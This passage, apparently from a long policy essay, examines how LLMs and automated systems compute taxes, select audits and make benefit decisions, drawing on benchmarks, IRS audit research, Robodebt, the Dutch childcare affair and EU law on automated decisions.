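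TaxCalcBench is closer to what a taxpayer needs. Bock and colleagues, who work for the tax software company Column Tax, gave models all the facts for 51 fairly simple federal returns. Under strict scoring, a return counts as correct only if every line they check matches exactly. The best model of mid-2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 32% of returns and 81% of individual lines right. Allowing an error of up to $5 on each line raised the share of correct returns to 52%.

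Many of the small errors came from calculating the tax with the bracket rates, when taxpayers with less than $100,000 of taxable income must use a printed table. In one case, Claude Opus 4 had to find the tax on $26,000 for a single parent filing as head of household. It took 10% of the first $16,550 and 12% of the rest, which gives $2,789. The table gives $2,792 for heads of household with taxable income from $26,000 up to $26,050. The $3 difference is trivial, but a model that ignores this instruction may ignore one that affects the tax more.

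The models of late 2026 do better, though less than one might expect. Han and colleagues tested them on returns for 2025, a year in which Congress changed many of the rules. GPT-6 got 38% of returns right unaided and 66% when it could search the web, so some of its mistakes probably came from not knowing the new law. *TaxLab*, a test from Columbia University's DAPLab, also requires the model to notice which facts are missing and ask a simulated taxpayer for them. Claude Opus 5.5 got every important field right in 64% of the 55 cases. Its errors were concentrated in a few areas, especially the deduction for medical and dental costs.

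AI models are now weaker at legal judgment than at arithmetic. Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench*, updated in September 2026, tests models on 193 corporate tax research questions. The leading model, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 88% on calculations. No model scored above 71% on questions about disputes and precedents, which require deciding which rulings apply. Fable answered only 49% of all questions completely and correctly, and a company that relied on its other answers could miss a required form or a deadline. These figures are approximate because an LLM marked the answers.

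### Letting the model write the program

The two methods can also work together. An LLM translates the law, the taxpayer's facts or both into code, and ordinary software then computes the answer. People can read and test the code, and the arithmetic no longer depends on the model.

Jurayj and colleagues used Prolog, a language for logical rules, to try this on SARA's 100 calculations. If the code did not run, the system gave no answer. They also estimated the cost of mistakes. If someone owes $20,000 and the system calculates $21,000, the cost is the $1,000 overpayment. If it calculates $12,000, the cost is a penalty of 20% of the missing $8,000, or $1,600. If it gives no answer, the cost is $270, the average amount Americans spend on filing.

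| Method | Right | Wrong | Declined | Average cost per return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 calculates directly | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299 |
| GPT-5 translates the law and the facts | 53 | 13 | 34 | $123 |
| o3 translates the law and the facts | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47 |
| GPT-5 translates the facts, and experts have coded the law | 86 | 9 | 5 | $16 |

GPT-5's second method got fewer answers right than its first but cost less than half as much, because declining to answer costs less than a serious mistake. The $16 figure is too low because it leaves out the experts' work and counts small underpayments as free. If the system calculated $16,000 in the example above, the cost would be counted as zero, even though the taxpayer would owe $4,000 plus interest if the tax office noticed.

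Comparing two answers can make the system safer still. Jurayj and colleagues used law already coded by experts and accepted an answer from GPT-4.1 only if its direct calculation matched the result of its code. The system got 47 cases right and none wrong. It declined the other 53, which would go to a human adviser.

Han and colleagues went further and had LLMs write the law's side of the program for whole tax forms. They divided each form into cells, such as the line for total income, and the LLM wrote a small function for each cell from the official instructions. They ran the program on sample returns with known answers, and the LLM rewrote the function for any cell that came out wrong. They then stopped changing the program and tested it on returns it had never processed.

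GPT-6's program got 95% of the 2025 returns right at the first attempt and 100% after repairs. Claude Opus 5.5's program improved from 52.5% to 85% when the model debugged it cell by cell, and to 95% when the model debugged it as a whole. The percentages suggest that the researchers scored the programs on 40 returns and the direct answers on 50, so the two sets of scores are not exactly comparable. But GPT-6 with web search got only about 33 of the 50 right, so even if all 33 were among the 40, it would have done worse than its own program.

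The program may still contain errors despite its perfect score on a few dozen returns, because those returns tested only 73% of its branches, the alternative paths for different kinds of taxpayer. The researchers also used Claude Code, an AI programming tool, to check mathematically whether 50 cells written by Opus matched the reference program for every possible input. Claude Code proved that 43 did. Six of the others contained errors by Opus, and the seventh revealed an error in the reference program, which used $400,000 for some widowed taxpayers instead of the $200,000 in the instructions.

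It therefore seems best to have an LLM write the tax calculation program once, before the filing season, instead of calculating each person's tax separately. A mistake in the program would affect more people, as it would with a single model in every court, but experts could look for it before anyone filed.

### Official calculators and chatbots

France's tax authority has calculated income tax since 1990 with M, a language it invented. In *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code*, Merigoux and colleagues counted 80,000 lines of M and 6,000 lines of hand-written code that patched gaps in the language. Only a handful of experts could maintain the system. The researchers worked out how it behaved, built Mlang to replace the software that runs the M code, and checked Mlang against the tax authority's private tests. The paper reports that the authority is now officially moving to Mlang.

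Mlang runs the existing code and does not rewrite the law in Catala. But when Merigoux and colleagues used Catala to code France's family benefits rules, they found a bug in the government's official calculator.

In the United States, the IRS ran a free service called Direct File, which asked people questions in plain language and used rule-based software to fill in their tax returns. It opened in 12 states in 2024 and expanded to 25 in 2025, when about 300,000 people used it. According to Han and colleagues, it took more than two years and cost $16 million to build. In November 2025, the IRS told states that it would not offer the service in 2026.

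Officials cited low use and high costs, and argued that private companies could do the job better. They did not cite calculation errors, so the closure is weak evidence against rules as code. The cost per return partly reflected the government's own choices, since tax software costs nearly as much to build for 300,000 people as for 30 million. LLMs could make the next service cheaper to build, but the government would still have to decide whether to compete with companies that sell tax software.

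Official chatbots answer questions about tax instead of calculating it, and some have given poor answers. In 2025, Canada's Auditor General tested Charlie, the Canada Revenue Agency's chatbot, and it answered only two of six questions correctly, though six questions are too few for a reliable error rate. The agency's staff did no better, giving accurate answers to only 17% of the auditors' general questions about personal tax.

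Newer models would probably beat both. The best model answered about 80% of questions correctly on *TaxEval*, a tax test that Vals AI retired in September 2026 because scores had stopped rising. But one wrong answer in five is a lot for a tax office, especially since people who follow its chatbot's bad advice generally still owe the tax. If the chatbot quoted the official guidance and linked to it, people could at least check the advice.

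### Who decides what an unclear rule means?

Whoever codes an ambiguous law has to choose one meaning without a legislature's vote or a court's ruling on that choice. Suppose Nadia spends 190 nights a year in her flat near the hospital and 175 in the house where her children live. A Treasury regulation says that the home where someone spends most of the year is "ordinarily" the principal residence, but it also lists other factors, including where the family lives. A programmer could easily code this as a count of nights. Nadia would then lose her $250,000 exclusion when she sold the house, without anyone having considered where her children live.

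She could file her return using a different reading of the law and defend it in court, but only if she knew that another reading existed. Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky, two American law professors, use the word "simplexity" for official explanations that make unclear law look simple. Tax software can have the same effect, and it may not let her choose the other reading.

Officials also settled ambiguities in paper forms and instructions, without a vote, long before anyone proposed rules as code. Coding can expose hidden choices, because a computer cannot run a rule that leaves "2 years" undefined. The objection is therefore strongest against code that outsiders cannot read, such as a private company's tax software. A tax office could answer much of the objection by publishing its code and listing the choices the coders made. It could also ask Nadia which home was her main one, explain the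 factors, and let her file according to her own reading, with a note.

The statute should still prevail when it conflicts with the code. If Congress enacted the program as law, an error like the $400,000 figure for widowed taxpayers would be binding until Congress corrected it. Treating a calculation as law has already done serious harm in Australia, where the government used a formula to claim welfare debts that people did not legally owe.

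### Finding loopholes

Once software can run the law, it can search the law for weaknesses. A program could try every sale date for Nadia and Tom and find that waiting ten months would save them $22,500. Waiting is ordinary planning, since Congress meant couples to qualify by living in the house. The same search across hundreds of sections might find combinations that nobody intended. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) proposes a system in which an LLM helps translate the law into a formal language and a planning program looks for sequences of steps that exploit the law.

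LLMs alone have had mixed results. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) found that GPT-4o struggled to find a known inconsistency in the US tax code without expert hints, and that a logic program was more reliable. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2025) asked models to fill in a missing step in known tax-avoidance schemes and to devise whole schemes from the relevant law. No model did this consistently, but OpenAI's o1-preview devised one scheme that appears new and workable. These models are now old, and current ones are probably better.

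The researchers hope governments will use such tools to close loopholes, but they posted the new scheme online, where tax advisers could read it as easily as officials. Advisers can also act faster. A firm that finds a loophole can sell it to clients within weeks, while the Treasury may need years to change a regulation, and Congress may never agree on a new law.

American courts can disregard a transaction that has no real purpose or economic effect apart from saving tax. Like "ordinary and necessary", this standard is vague and therefore hard to code, so software that searches for loopholes cannot easily get around it. A scheme that satisfies every coded rule may still fail in court, so replacing all vague standards with exact rules would make tax easier to calculate but also easier to avoid.

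Governments would gain most by searching a tax bill for loopholes before the vote, when advisers cannot yet sell them and legislators can close each one with a single amendment. The Treasury could run the search on each draft and give the results to the committee, which would then have to decide whether each loophole was a mistake or had been added as a favour at someone's request.

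## Choosing which taxpayers to audit

Software can check the sums on every tax return, but an audit, in which a taxpayer has to prove what the return claims, takes up an official's time. The IRS audited about one in 190 of the returns that Americans filed for 2014. It tries to choose audits that will narrow the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay, which it projected at $696 billion for 2022. When it chooses badly, it ends up with a no-change audit, which leaves the tax bill roughly unchanged. This wastes the official's time, and the taxpayer may have waited months for a refund that was correct.

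### From tax return to audit letter

Suppose Dana, a school bus driver, claims the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which tops up the income of low-paid workers and is worth much more to those with children. The IRS combines her return with data it already holds, such as her employer's report of her wages and official records of births and child custody. Software first looks for obvious mistakes, like a wrong total or missing wages, and the IRS can correct many of these without an audit.

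A model then scores the return. The IRS has used statistical scores since the 1970s. In Accounting Today's *IRS AI projects fall by the wayside due to staff cuts*, Tom O'Saben of the National Association of Tax Professionals describes the traditional score as "a grade on a tax return". The IRS can rank returns by score and work down the list as far as staffing allows. In many programmes an examiner then picks out the doubtful claims and decides whether to contact the taxpayer.

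Dana's return might not get that individual review. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports that one program selected about three-quarters of the EITC returns audited for 2014, without manual review. Dana would receive a letter asking for proof that her son lived with her for more than half the year. In about two-thirds of EITC audits, the IRS held back the refund in the meantime. It generally refuses the claim if no reply arrives by the deadline. The model officially only chooses whom to question, but being chosen would cost Dana the credit if she had moved house and never saw the letter.

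Because past audits cover only the people auditors chose, the IRS also audits a random sample of returns almost line by line, including nearly 72,000 for 2010 to 2014. These audits show how often each kind of taxpayer makes mistakes, and researchers can use them to estimate what a different selection method would have found. Ordinary mail audits are a poorer guide, because a model trained on their results would partly learn to predict who doesn't answer letters. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which up to 75% of EITC mail audits went against the taxpayer because a letter went unanswered or undelivered, or the reply was inadequate.

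### Most mistakes or most money?

Somebody has to decide what a model should look for before it is built. Suppose a tax office can audit 100 returns and has two kinds to choose from. Parents claiming a credit often make small mistakes because the rules are complicated, while business owners make fewer but much larger mistakes.

| | Parents claiming a credit | Business owners |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a return contains an error | 80% | 40% |
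| Average unpaid tax when there is an error | $1,500 | $20,000 |
| Tax found by 100 audits | $120,000 | $800,000 |
| No-change audits out of 100 | 20 | 60 |
| Cost to the tax office of each audit | $25 | $400 |

A model that ranks returns by the likelihood of an error puts the parents first. To rank them by the money an audit is expected to find, the model multiplies that likelihood by the size of the error. This gives 0.8 × $1,500 = $1,200 for a parent and 0.4 × $20,000 = $8,000 for a business owner, so the business owners come first. With 100 audits, the office then finds nearly seven times as much tax, but the number of people audited whose returns were correct rises from 20 to 60.

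Audit costs can reverse the order again. A tax office finds $48 for each dollar it spends auditing parents, and $20 for each dollar it spends auditing business owners. With only $4,000 to spend, it would find $192,000 by auditing 160 parents, but $80,000 by auditing ten business owners. This calculation leaves out any hardship to the parents, who may need the refund for rent.

Black and colleagues tested these targets on the IRS's random audits. Each method selected 0.644% of taxpayers, the average audit rate at the time.

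| Method | Unpaid tax found per year | No-change audits |
|---|---|---|
| A simple formula like the IRS's traditional one, aimed at likely errors | $6.1 billion | 12.8% |
| A more flexible machine-learning model, aimed at likely errors | $3.1 billion | 3.5% |
| The same kind of model, aimed at dollars | $10.2 billion | 23.3% |

The more flexible model was much better at finding errors, but it found half as much money as the simple formula. It selected nobody from the highest-earning fifth of taxpayers, whose errors are harder to predict. Targeting the amount of money rather than the likelihood of an error moved audits towards people with high incomes. When the researchers kept targeting likelihood but forced the model to treat income groups more equally, most versions found less money, and one found only $0.5 billion. Ranking taxpayers by the return on the IRS's costs sent almost all the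 audits to people with lower incomes, as in the example.

The first row only approximates the IRS's formula, which is confidential. Random audits miss some evasion by the rich, so the dollar target may be even better than it looks.

### Why Black taxpayers face more audits

The IRS does not ask taxpayers for their race, and its models do not use it. But Elzayn and colleagues, who had access to 148 million anonymised returns for 2014, found that Black taxpayers were far more likely to be audited.

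The researchers first estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from their first name, surname and small neighbourhood, typically of 600 to 3,000 people. They then calculated the gap in audit rates between Black and non-Black taxpayers in two ways. One method counts a person with a 70% probability as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black one. This mixes the two groups, so it makes the gap look too small. The other fits a straight line to audit rates as the probability rises from 0 to 1. It makes the gap look too big, because names and neighbourhoods can also reflect differences in income. North Carolina's voter records, which include race, supported the assumption that the true gap lies between the two estimates.

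By these estimates, the audit rate for Black taxpayers was 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points higher than for everyone else, or 2.9 to 4.7 times as high. Black Americans are more likely to claim the EITC, and the IRS audits EITC claims heavily, but that explains only part of the gap. Among EITC claimants, Black taxpayers were 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely as others to face an audit. They also faced audits more often than other claimants who had underreported similar amounts.

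Much of the difference comes from what the IRS chose to look for. Its main EITC program looks for overclaimed credits rather than all unpaid tax. Elzayn and colleagues simulated audits aimed at each target, keeping the audit rate for EITC claimants at about 1.45%.

| How the EITC returns are chosen | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| The IRS's actual choices for 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
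| A model that predicts overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| A model that predicts all unpaid tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |

Some business owners hide so much income that they appear poor enough for the EITC. They owe the largest sums, and they are disproportionately not Black. A model that ranks returns by overclaimed credits places many of these owners too low, because the credit is only part of what they owe. It selects more parents like Dana instead. Mistakes about which children a taxpayer can claim are more common on Black taxpayers' returns, probably in part because Black Americans are less likely to be married and the rules stop people from claiming an unmarried partner's child.

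Elzayn and colleagues found that the racial gap depended on whether the model counted only overclaimed credits or all unpaid tax. They found no evidence that it depended on whether the model predicted the likelihood of an overclaimed credit or its size. Prediction errors probably added to the gap, since even a perfect search for overclaimed credits would have produced only about half of it.

The IRS has decent reasons to concentrate on credits. About 32% of EITC payments were improper in 2022, many because of honest mistakes, and an average EITC audit takes only five hours, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits*. Stopping a wrong payment is also easier than recovering it later. If the IRS looked for all unpaid tax, the share of audited EITC returns that involve a substantial business would rise from 3% to 93%, and those audits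 cost about $370 each instead of $23. The extra tax they found would far exceed the extra cost, but the IRS would need more trained examiners or have to do fewer audits.

In September 2023 Danny Werfel, then the IRS commissioner, promised to substantially reduce mail audits focused on the EITC and some other credits, and to change how the agency selected EITC returns. The IRS also planned to study whether it could examine more business claims by mail, which would make the broader target cheaper to pursue. No published figures seem to show whether the racial gap has narrowed since.

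### More revenue with fewer auditors?

AI use at the IRS has grown quickly. The IRS reported 10 uses in August 2022. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) counted 126 as of June 2025 in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), its March review for Congress. Part of the increase came from older systems being listed late, and 77 of the 126 uses were still in development. Of the 43 uses aimed at tax compliance and fraud, 18 were in operation.

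Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told legislators in May 2025 that an "AI boom" would help make up for the IRS's staff cuts, according to FedScoop's *IRS cuts may mean agency's 'AI efforts will not succeed,' GAO says*. But the cuts also took 63 employees who had worked on AI from the IRS's research unit, and more than three-quarters of the team that oversees AI. GAO found that the agency had no plan to replace the missing skills and nobody in charge of AI investment as a whole. Two units had built similar tools to examine the same tax form. An official said the IRS might shelve one model for choosing audits because it might not have the staff to carry out the audits. Fewer audits would also leave less data for training the next model.

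The IRS has agreed to follow GAO's recommendations, and its leaders say the agency is doing well. In April 2026 its chief executive, Frank Bisignano, told senators that enforcement revenue was up 12%, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS CEO Promises Audits of Wealthy as Democrats Slam Worker Cuts* (2026). Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows* reports that the rise covers only the five months from October 2025.

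In the previous budget year, IRS enforcement revenue fell from a record $98.7 billion to $93.8 billion, and audit revenue fell by 35%, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *IRS Tax Revenue Surged to Record High in FY 2025*. The number of staff working on audits and collection dropped from 27,217 in late 2024 to 17,517 in January 2026 (Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections*).

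The 12% rise is weak evidence that AI has made up for these losses. Audits can take years, so much of the money probably came from cases that examiners opened before the cuts. Audits also bring in only a small part of enforcement revenue. CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following workforce reductions, Treasury watchdog finds* puts the fall in audit revenue at $3.5 billion. If that was a 35% drop, audits still brought in about $6.5 billion, or 7% of the total. The rest comes from work such as collecting known debts, and that revenue could rise by 12% without any improvement in audit selection. A few large cases also affect the total. Bisignano said the IRS had collected about $2 billion from its five largest cases, while 12% of an average five months' enforcement revenue is less than $5 billion.

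AI may still have helped, but the IRS could not show how much. GAO found that the IRS does not measure what each system contributes to the agency's goals, and that more than a quarter of the entries in its AI inventory stated no expected benefit. Even so, Bisignano now wants an "AI-first IRS", according to *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* (Heckman, 2026). *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) describes a review that found hundreds of AI uses, including some whose risks the IRS had not yet assessed.

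A better test would let software choose half of the audits and experienced inspectors the other half. Senegal's tax authority did this in an experiment that Pierre Bachas, Anne Brockmeyer and colleagues describe in *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*. The audits that the software chose found almost 90% less evasion than the ones inspectors chose, and inspectors were less likely to carry them out. The software used a simple risk score and incomplete data, while the inspectors knew the local firms. The researchers calculated that even machine learning would have improved the results only moderately. Software might do much better in a tax office with better records, but the experiment is a good reason to run such a trial before replacing inspectors who know the taxpayers.

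### What AI agents may decide

AI agents are unlikely to have caused much of the IRS's extra revenue, although some accounts credit them with it. Greenback Tax Services' *IRS AI Agents Drive 12% Enforcement Revenue Surge With 25% Fewer Staff* reports that three IRS divisions use Agentforce, a system from the software company Salesforce. When the plan became public in November 2025, these were the legal office, the service that helps taxpayers in difficulty and the office that hears appeals, none of which chooses returns for audit.

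The agents are meant to help staff with tasks such as searching records and summarising cases. Salesforce reportedly said that they would not make final decisions or pay out money. This limit is sensible, but it would be more reassuring if the IRS published it as a rule. The agency's February 2026 AI policy requires a team of experts to review "high-impact" uses, those that are a main basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects. An agent that only summarises an appeal might not count as high-impact, even though a summary that left out Dana's school records could lose her the case.

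In most of the IRS compliance systems GAO examined, AI produces a score or recommendation and an official decides whether to investigate. Two systems, both concerning identity theft, act without waiting for a person. One determines whether to give relief to taxpayers whose accounts the IRS had previously flagged. The other pauses a refund, and an employee then decides whether to release it. Pausing a refund is easy to reverse and can stop a thief from collecting someone else's money, but it is still serious for a person who needs the refund that week.

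### Should the models stay secret?

The IRS keeps most details of audit selection confidential, and it could withhold 65 of its 126 AI uses from public lists because they were sensitive or exempt research. The main argument for secrecy is that cheats could use the details to avoid detection. If a dishonest business owner knew that claiming more than 60% of income as expenses triggered an audit, he could claim 59%, while an honest owner whose expenses were 65% would still be audited. Publishing the threshold would therefore help cheats and increase the share of audits that fall on honest people.

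But taxpayers cannot see their scores, so they cannot contest them. Dana can dispute the result of an audit, first with the IRS and then in court, but she cannot find out whether a wrong record led the model to pick her. The same record could cause another audit next year. Some of these errors affect one group more than another. Elzayn and colleagues found that the birth records the IRS uses to check claims more often lacked the father's name when the child appeared on a Black taxpayer's return.

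Secrecy also made the racial gap harder to discover. According to Stanford HAI's *IRS Disproportionately Audits Black Taxpayers*, researchers got access to the data only after a 2021 executive order required federal agencies to examine how their programmes affected racial equity. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so a similar study might be harder to arrange now.

The IRS could publish what each model looks for, how many of its audits end in no change and how the results differ between groups. This would not help anyone to cheat if the exact clues and thresholds stayed secret. Outside researchers could test the rest under confidentiality rules, as Elzayn and colleagues did. Some of the present secrecy seems to protect nothing. The Treasury's January 2026 list described only 25 of the 61 AI uses that the IRS could have made public, while GAO (2026) published details of 57.

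European law may not force tax offices to be more open. The EU's AI Act puts strict duties on many systems used in law enforcement, but its preamble says that systems meant for administrative proceedings by tax authorities should not count as high-risk law enforcement systems. Those duties therefore probably don't apply to a model that picks returns for ordinary audits, though they may apply to one built for criminal tax investigations. The Act also treats software as high-risk if public authorities use it to judge who is eligible for essential benefits, the area where the Dutch childcare benefits affair occurred. A credit like Dana's is both a tax rule and a benefit, so a European tax office that used AI to check one could face a dispute over which part of the Act applies.

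## Who answers for an automated decision

If an IRS examiner refuses Dana's tax credit, Dana can find out which official made the decision, ask for the reasons, and contest it before someone with the power to change it. If the refusal was wrong, the agency has to pay her. Accountability for a public decision needs all four of these parts, and automation can unintentionally remove any of them.

| Part of accountability | How automation can remove it |
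|---|---|
| Someone made the decision | Software sends the letter, and each official handled only a piece of the process |
| Someone can give reasons | The letter states a debt or a score without the steps that produced it |
| The person can contest it | She has to disprove the figure by a deadline, using records she no longer has |
| Someone bears the cost of error | She pays first, and the agency counts her money as a saving |

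Australia's Robodebt scheme damaged all four parts, and it used nothing more advanced than division.

### How averaging creates a false debt

Australians on Newstart, the main unemployment benefit at the time, reported their earnings every fortnight to Centrelink, the government's benefits service. By law, each fortnight's payment depended on that fortnight's income. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government compared these reports with yearly incomes in tax records. If a recipient did not fill in the details, the software divided the tax figure evenly over the period of employment, a method called income averaging.

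Suppose Mia is employed as a casual worker at a warehouse all year. For 13 fortnights she earns $1,500 a fortnight (in Australian dollars) and claims no benefits. For the next 13 she gets no shifts and receives the full Newstart payment for a single person without children, which was $538.80 a fortnight in September 2017. Under the income test in YourLifeChoices' *Newstart rates and thresholds 20 September* (2017), the first $104 of a fortnight's income did not affect the payment. Each dollar from $104 to $254 reduced it by 50 cents, and each dollar above $254 reduced it by 60 cents.

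Mia earned nothing while she was on Newstart, so she was paid correctly. But the tax record shows one job that lasted all year and paid $19,500. Dividing this by 26 gives $750 a fortnight, which would reduce her payment by:

> 0.5 × ($254 − $104) + 0.6 × ($750 − $254) = $75 + $297.60 = $372.60

The software therefore calculates that she should have received only $166.20 a fortnight and that she owes $4,843.80 for the 13 fortnights, although she owes nothing.

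The calculation would have been right if Mia had earned $750 every fortnight, but very few recipients had steady earnings. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* reports that among people with earnings, less than 3% of those on youth payments and about 5% of those on Newstart had a stable income over the year. Employers did not have to tell the tax office when in the year somebody had worked, and in 2016 about half the records Centrelink received showed a full year's employment.

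### Proving a negative

Before Robodebt, an officer checked each discrepancy between benefit claims and tax records, and could ask the employer for dates. Parliament of Australia's *Data matching*, a chapter from a Senate inquiry, reports that about a quarter of the discrepancies in 2009–10 disappeared once someone had checked. Robodebt's automated system left the checking to the recipients, which saved so much staff time that the department went from 20,000 cases a year to between 10,000 and 20,000 a week. If a quarter of the new discrepancies also had innocent explanations, 2,500 to 5,000 people a week had to prove they had done nothing wrong.

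Mia would get a letter asking her to confirm or update her income. The software would use the average if she ignored the letter, or if she truthfully confirmed that she had earned $19,500 that year but did not break the figure down by fortnight. To clear herself she needed payslips or bank statements, sometimes from as far back as 2010. The department had legal powers to get old records from an employer, but she had no such powers. If she failed, the government could take the money from her later benefits, her tax refund or her bank account.

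The debt letter told people they could seek a review, and some who did won. Justice Murphy (2021), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, counted about 29 tribunal decisions up to May 2017 that rejected averaging as proof of a debt. The government neither changed the system nor appealed to a court, whose ruling could have settled the question for everyone. It conceded only in November 2019, in a test case brought by Deanna Amato. She had worked full-time for half a year before becoming a student, and the software had spread her wages over the months when she was studying. A right to contest a decision protects those who use it, but a department that accepts each defeat without appealing can keep sending the same letter to everyone else.

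### What officials knew, and who paid

The government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. The program did exactly what officials had designed it to do, so nobody could blame the unlawful claims on unpredictable software.

A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, established in 2023 what those officials had known. Justice Beach (2026) quotes its main findings in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. In late 2014, lawyers in the social services department warned that averaging might not comply with the law. In February 2015, two ministers received a memo stating that the plan would need new legislation. By 3 March, the proposal for Cabinet stated that no legislation was needed and that the method of assessing income would not change, which was false.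 Ministers expected the wider package to save $1.7 billion over five years.

The commission found that Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal advice had apparently been reversed. Morrison rejected this finding. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) reprints the commissioner's remark on "how little interest there seems to have been in ensuring the Scheme's legality".

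Few people have faced consequences. The royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which cleared four of them, including Morrison. According to the NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, one of the remaining two intentionally misled colleagues while they prepared the Cabinet proposal, and the other misled the Ombudsman in 2017. Neither will be prosecuted, because their key admissions cannot be used in a criminal trial.

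The government as a whole has paid much more. In 2021 Murphy approved a settlement of $112 million, on top of refunds and cancelled debts. He saw little evidence then that officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and wrote that one should usually choose "a stuff-up" over a conspiracy as the explanation. The royal commission later published thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen. The claimants reopened the case, and in June 2026 Beach approved another $475 million in compensation, plus up to $73.5 million for legal and administrative costs. He thought it would have been easy to establish the government's liability for what its officials did.

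People who repaid a false debt can take $1,750 without proving any harm. Those who lost more can ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to $50,000 for a psychiatric illness. In *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026, Services Australia says it expects the fixed payments to arrive by March 2027 and the first individual payments in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

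The two settlements come to about $660 million. Taxpayers will pay this, so the cost of the error has largely fallen on people who had no part in it. AAP's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* puts the total cost to the government above $2.4 billion. That figure matches the sum of the settlements and the withdrawn debts, but the government lost nothing by withdrawing debts it had no right to claim.

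### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority also pays childcare benefit. From 2013 it used a machine-learning model to score claims by how likely they were to be wrong, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* found that these officials got no explanation of why the model had selected a claim.

The model used Dutch nationality as an input, so if two parents made identical claims, the one without it could get a higher risk score and be investigated. The authority had to check that foreign claimants were living in the country lawfully, but it could have done so without treating nationality as a sign of risk. The Dutch data protection regulator ruled in 2020 that the practice was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the authority €2.75 million.

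The most damage came after an investigation. Suppose a parent's childcare cost €10,000, the benefit covered €9,000, and she paid only €800 of her €1,000 share. The authority could demand the whole €9,000 back, rather than an amount in proportion to the missing €200. The country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. Officials also decided that many parents had acted with intent or gross negligence, which barred them from an ordinary repayment plan. Families lost their homes, and the authorities took more than a thousand children of affected parents into care.

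A parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. Mark Rutte's party won the election in March 2021, and he then led another government of the same four parties. The state promised every affected parent at least €30,000 and has accepted about 40,000 parents as victims.

People, not the model, were responsible for most of this. Many of the first victims were clients of childminding agencies that human investigators had chosen to pursue. If the model had picked claims at random, other families would have lost everything because of €200. But the model did influence which families were affected. It also made discrimination harder to challenge, because a parent who suspected that her nationality had counted against her could not see her score, and the official handling her file could not explain it.

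### Michigan, and what carries over to language models

From 2013 to 2015, Michigan used a system called MiDAS to detect fraud in unemployment claims. Like Robodebt, it could spread wages evenly over a period when someone had worked for only part of it. It then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person had stopped checking, and treated silence as grounds for finding fraud. The penalty could be four times the alleged overpayment. When the state first reviewed 22,427 of the automated findings, 93% were wrong. A wider review of about 40,000 found that 85% were wrong. In 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for the victims.

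None of these systems used an LLM. Robodebt and MiDAS mostly applied fixed rules, and the Dutch model produced scores. But several of their faults would remain if agencies used LLMs instead. An agency that treats a failure to reply as guilt will punish people who moved house and never got its letter, whether a formula or an LLM wrote it. An agency that counts every recovered dollar as a success has little reason to look for mistakes. A better-written letter might do more harm if it persuaded more people to pay money they didn't owe.

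An LLM would probably make different errors. Averaging was a single mistake, which officials could correct for everyone at once. An LLM that read 400,000 files might misread a payslip in one and overlook a job in another, and officials might have to reopen every file to find those mistakes. But an LLM could also do some of the work that Robodebt abandoned, such as going through Mia's bank statements, sorting her wages by fortnight and flagging that a casual worker's income probably varied.

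### The European right to a human decision

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are three exceptions: the person explicitly consents, the decision is necessary for a contract, or a law authorises it and provides safeguards. Under the first two exceptions, the person can still insist that a human intervene and hear their side. The regulation's preamble includes monitoring tax evasion as a purpose for which a law may authorise such decisions, so a legislature can exempt much of a tax office's work.

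An agency could try to get around the word "solely" by having a clerk approve every result, but the EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023. A bank had refused a German woman a loan because of a low score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Under SCHUFA's reading, neither company would have had to explain the refusal, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

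The Dutch risk scores look similar, because an official who knows only that a score is high has to rely on it heavily. Audit scores are a harder case, because opening an audit may not affect someone significantly enough, but holding back a refund they need for rent might.

In February 2025 the same court ruled on what an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to learn, in a form she could understand, which of her personal data had been used and how. A complicated formula is not enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result may be. If the company claims a trade secret, it has to show the details to a court or regulator, which decides what she may see.

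This is a sensible standard, and it would have exposed Robodebt quickly. An honest explanation would have shown Mia that she would owe nothing if the software had used her actual earnings for each fortnight. But a right to an explanation, like a right to appeal, mainly helps people who know about it and ask.

### A letter that nobody decided to send

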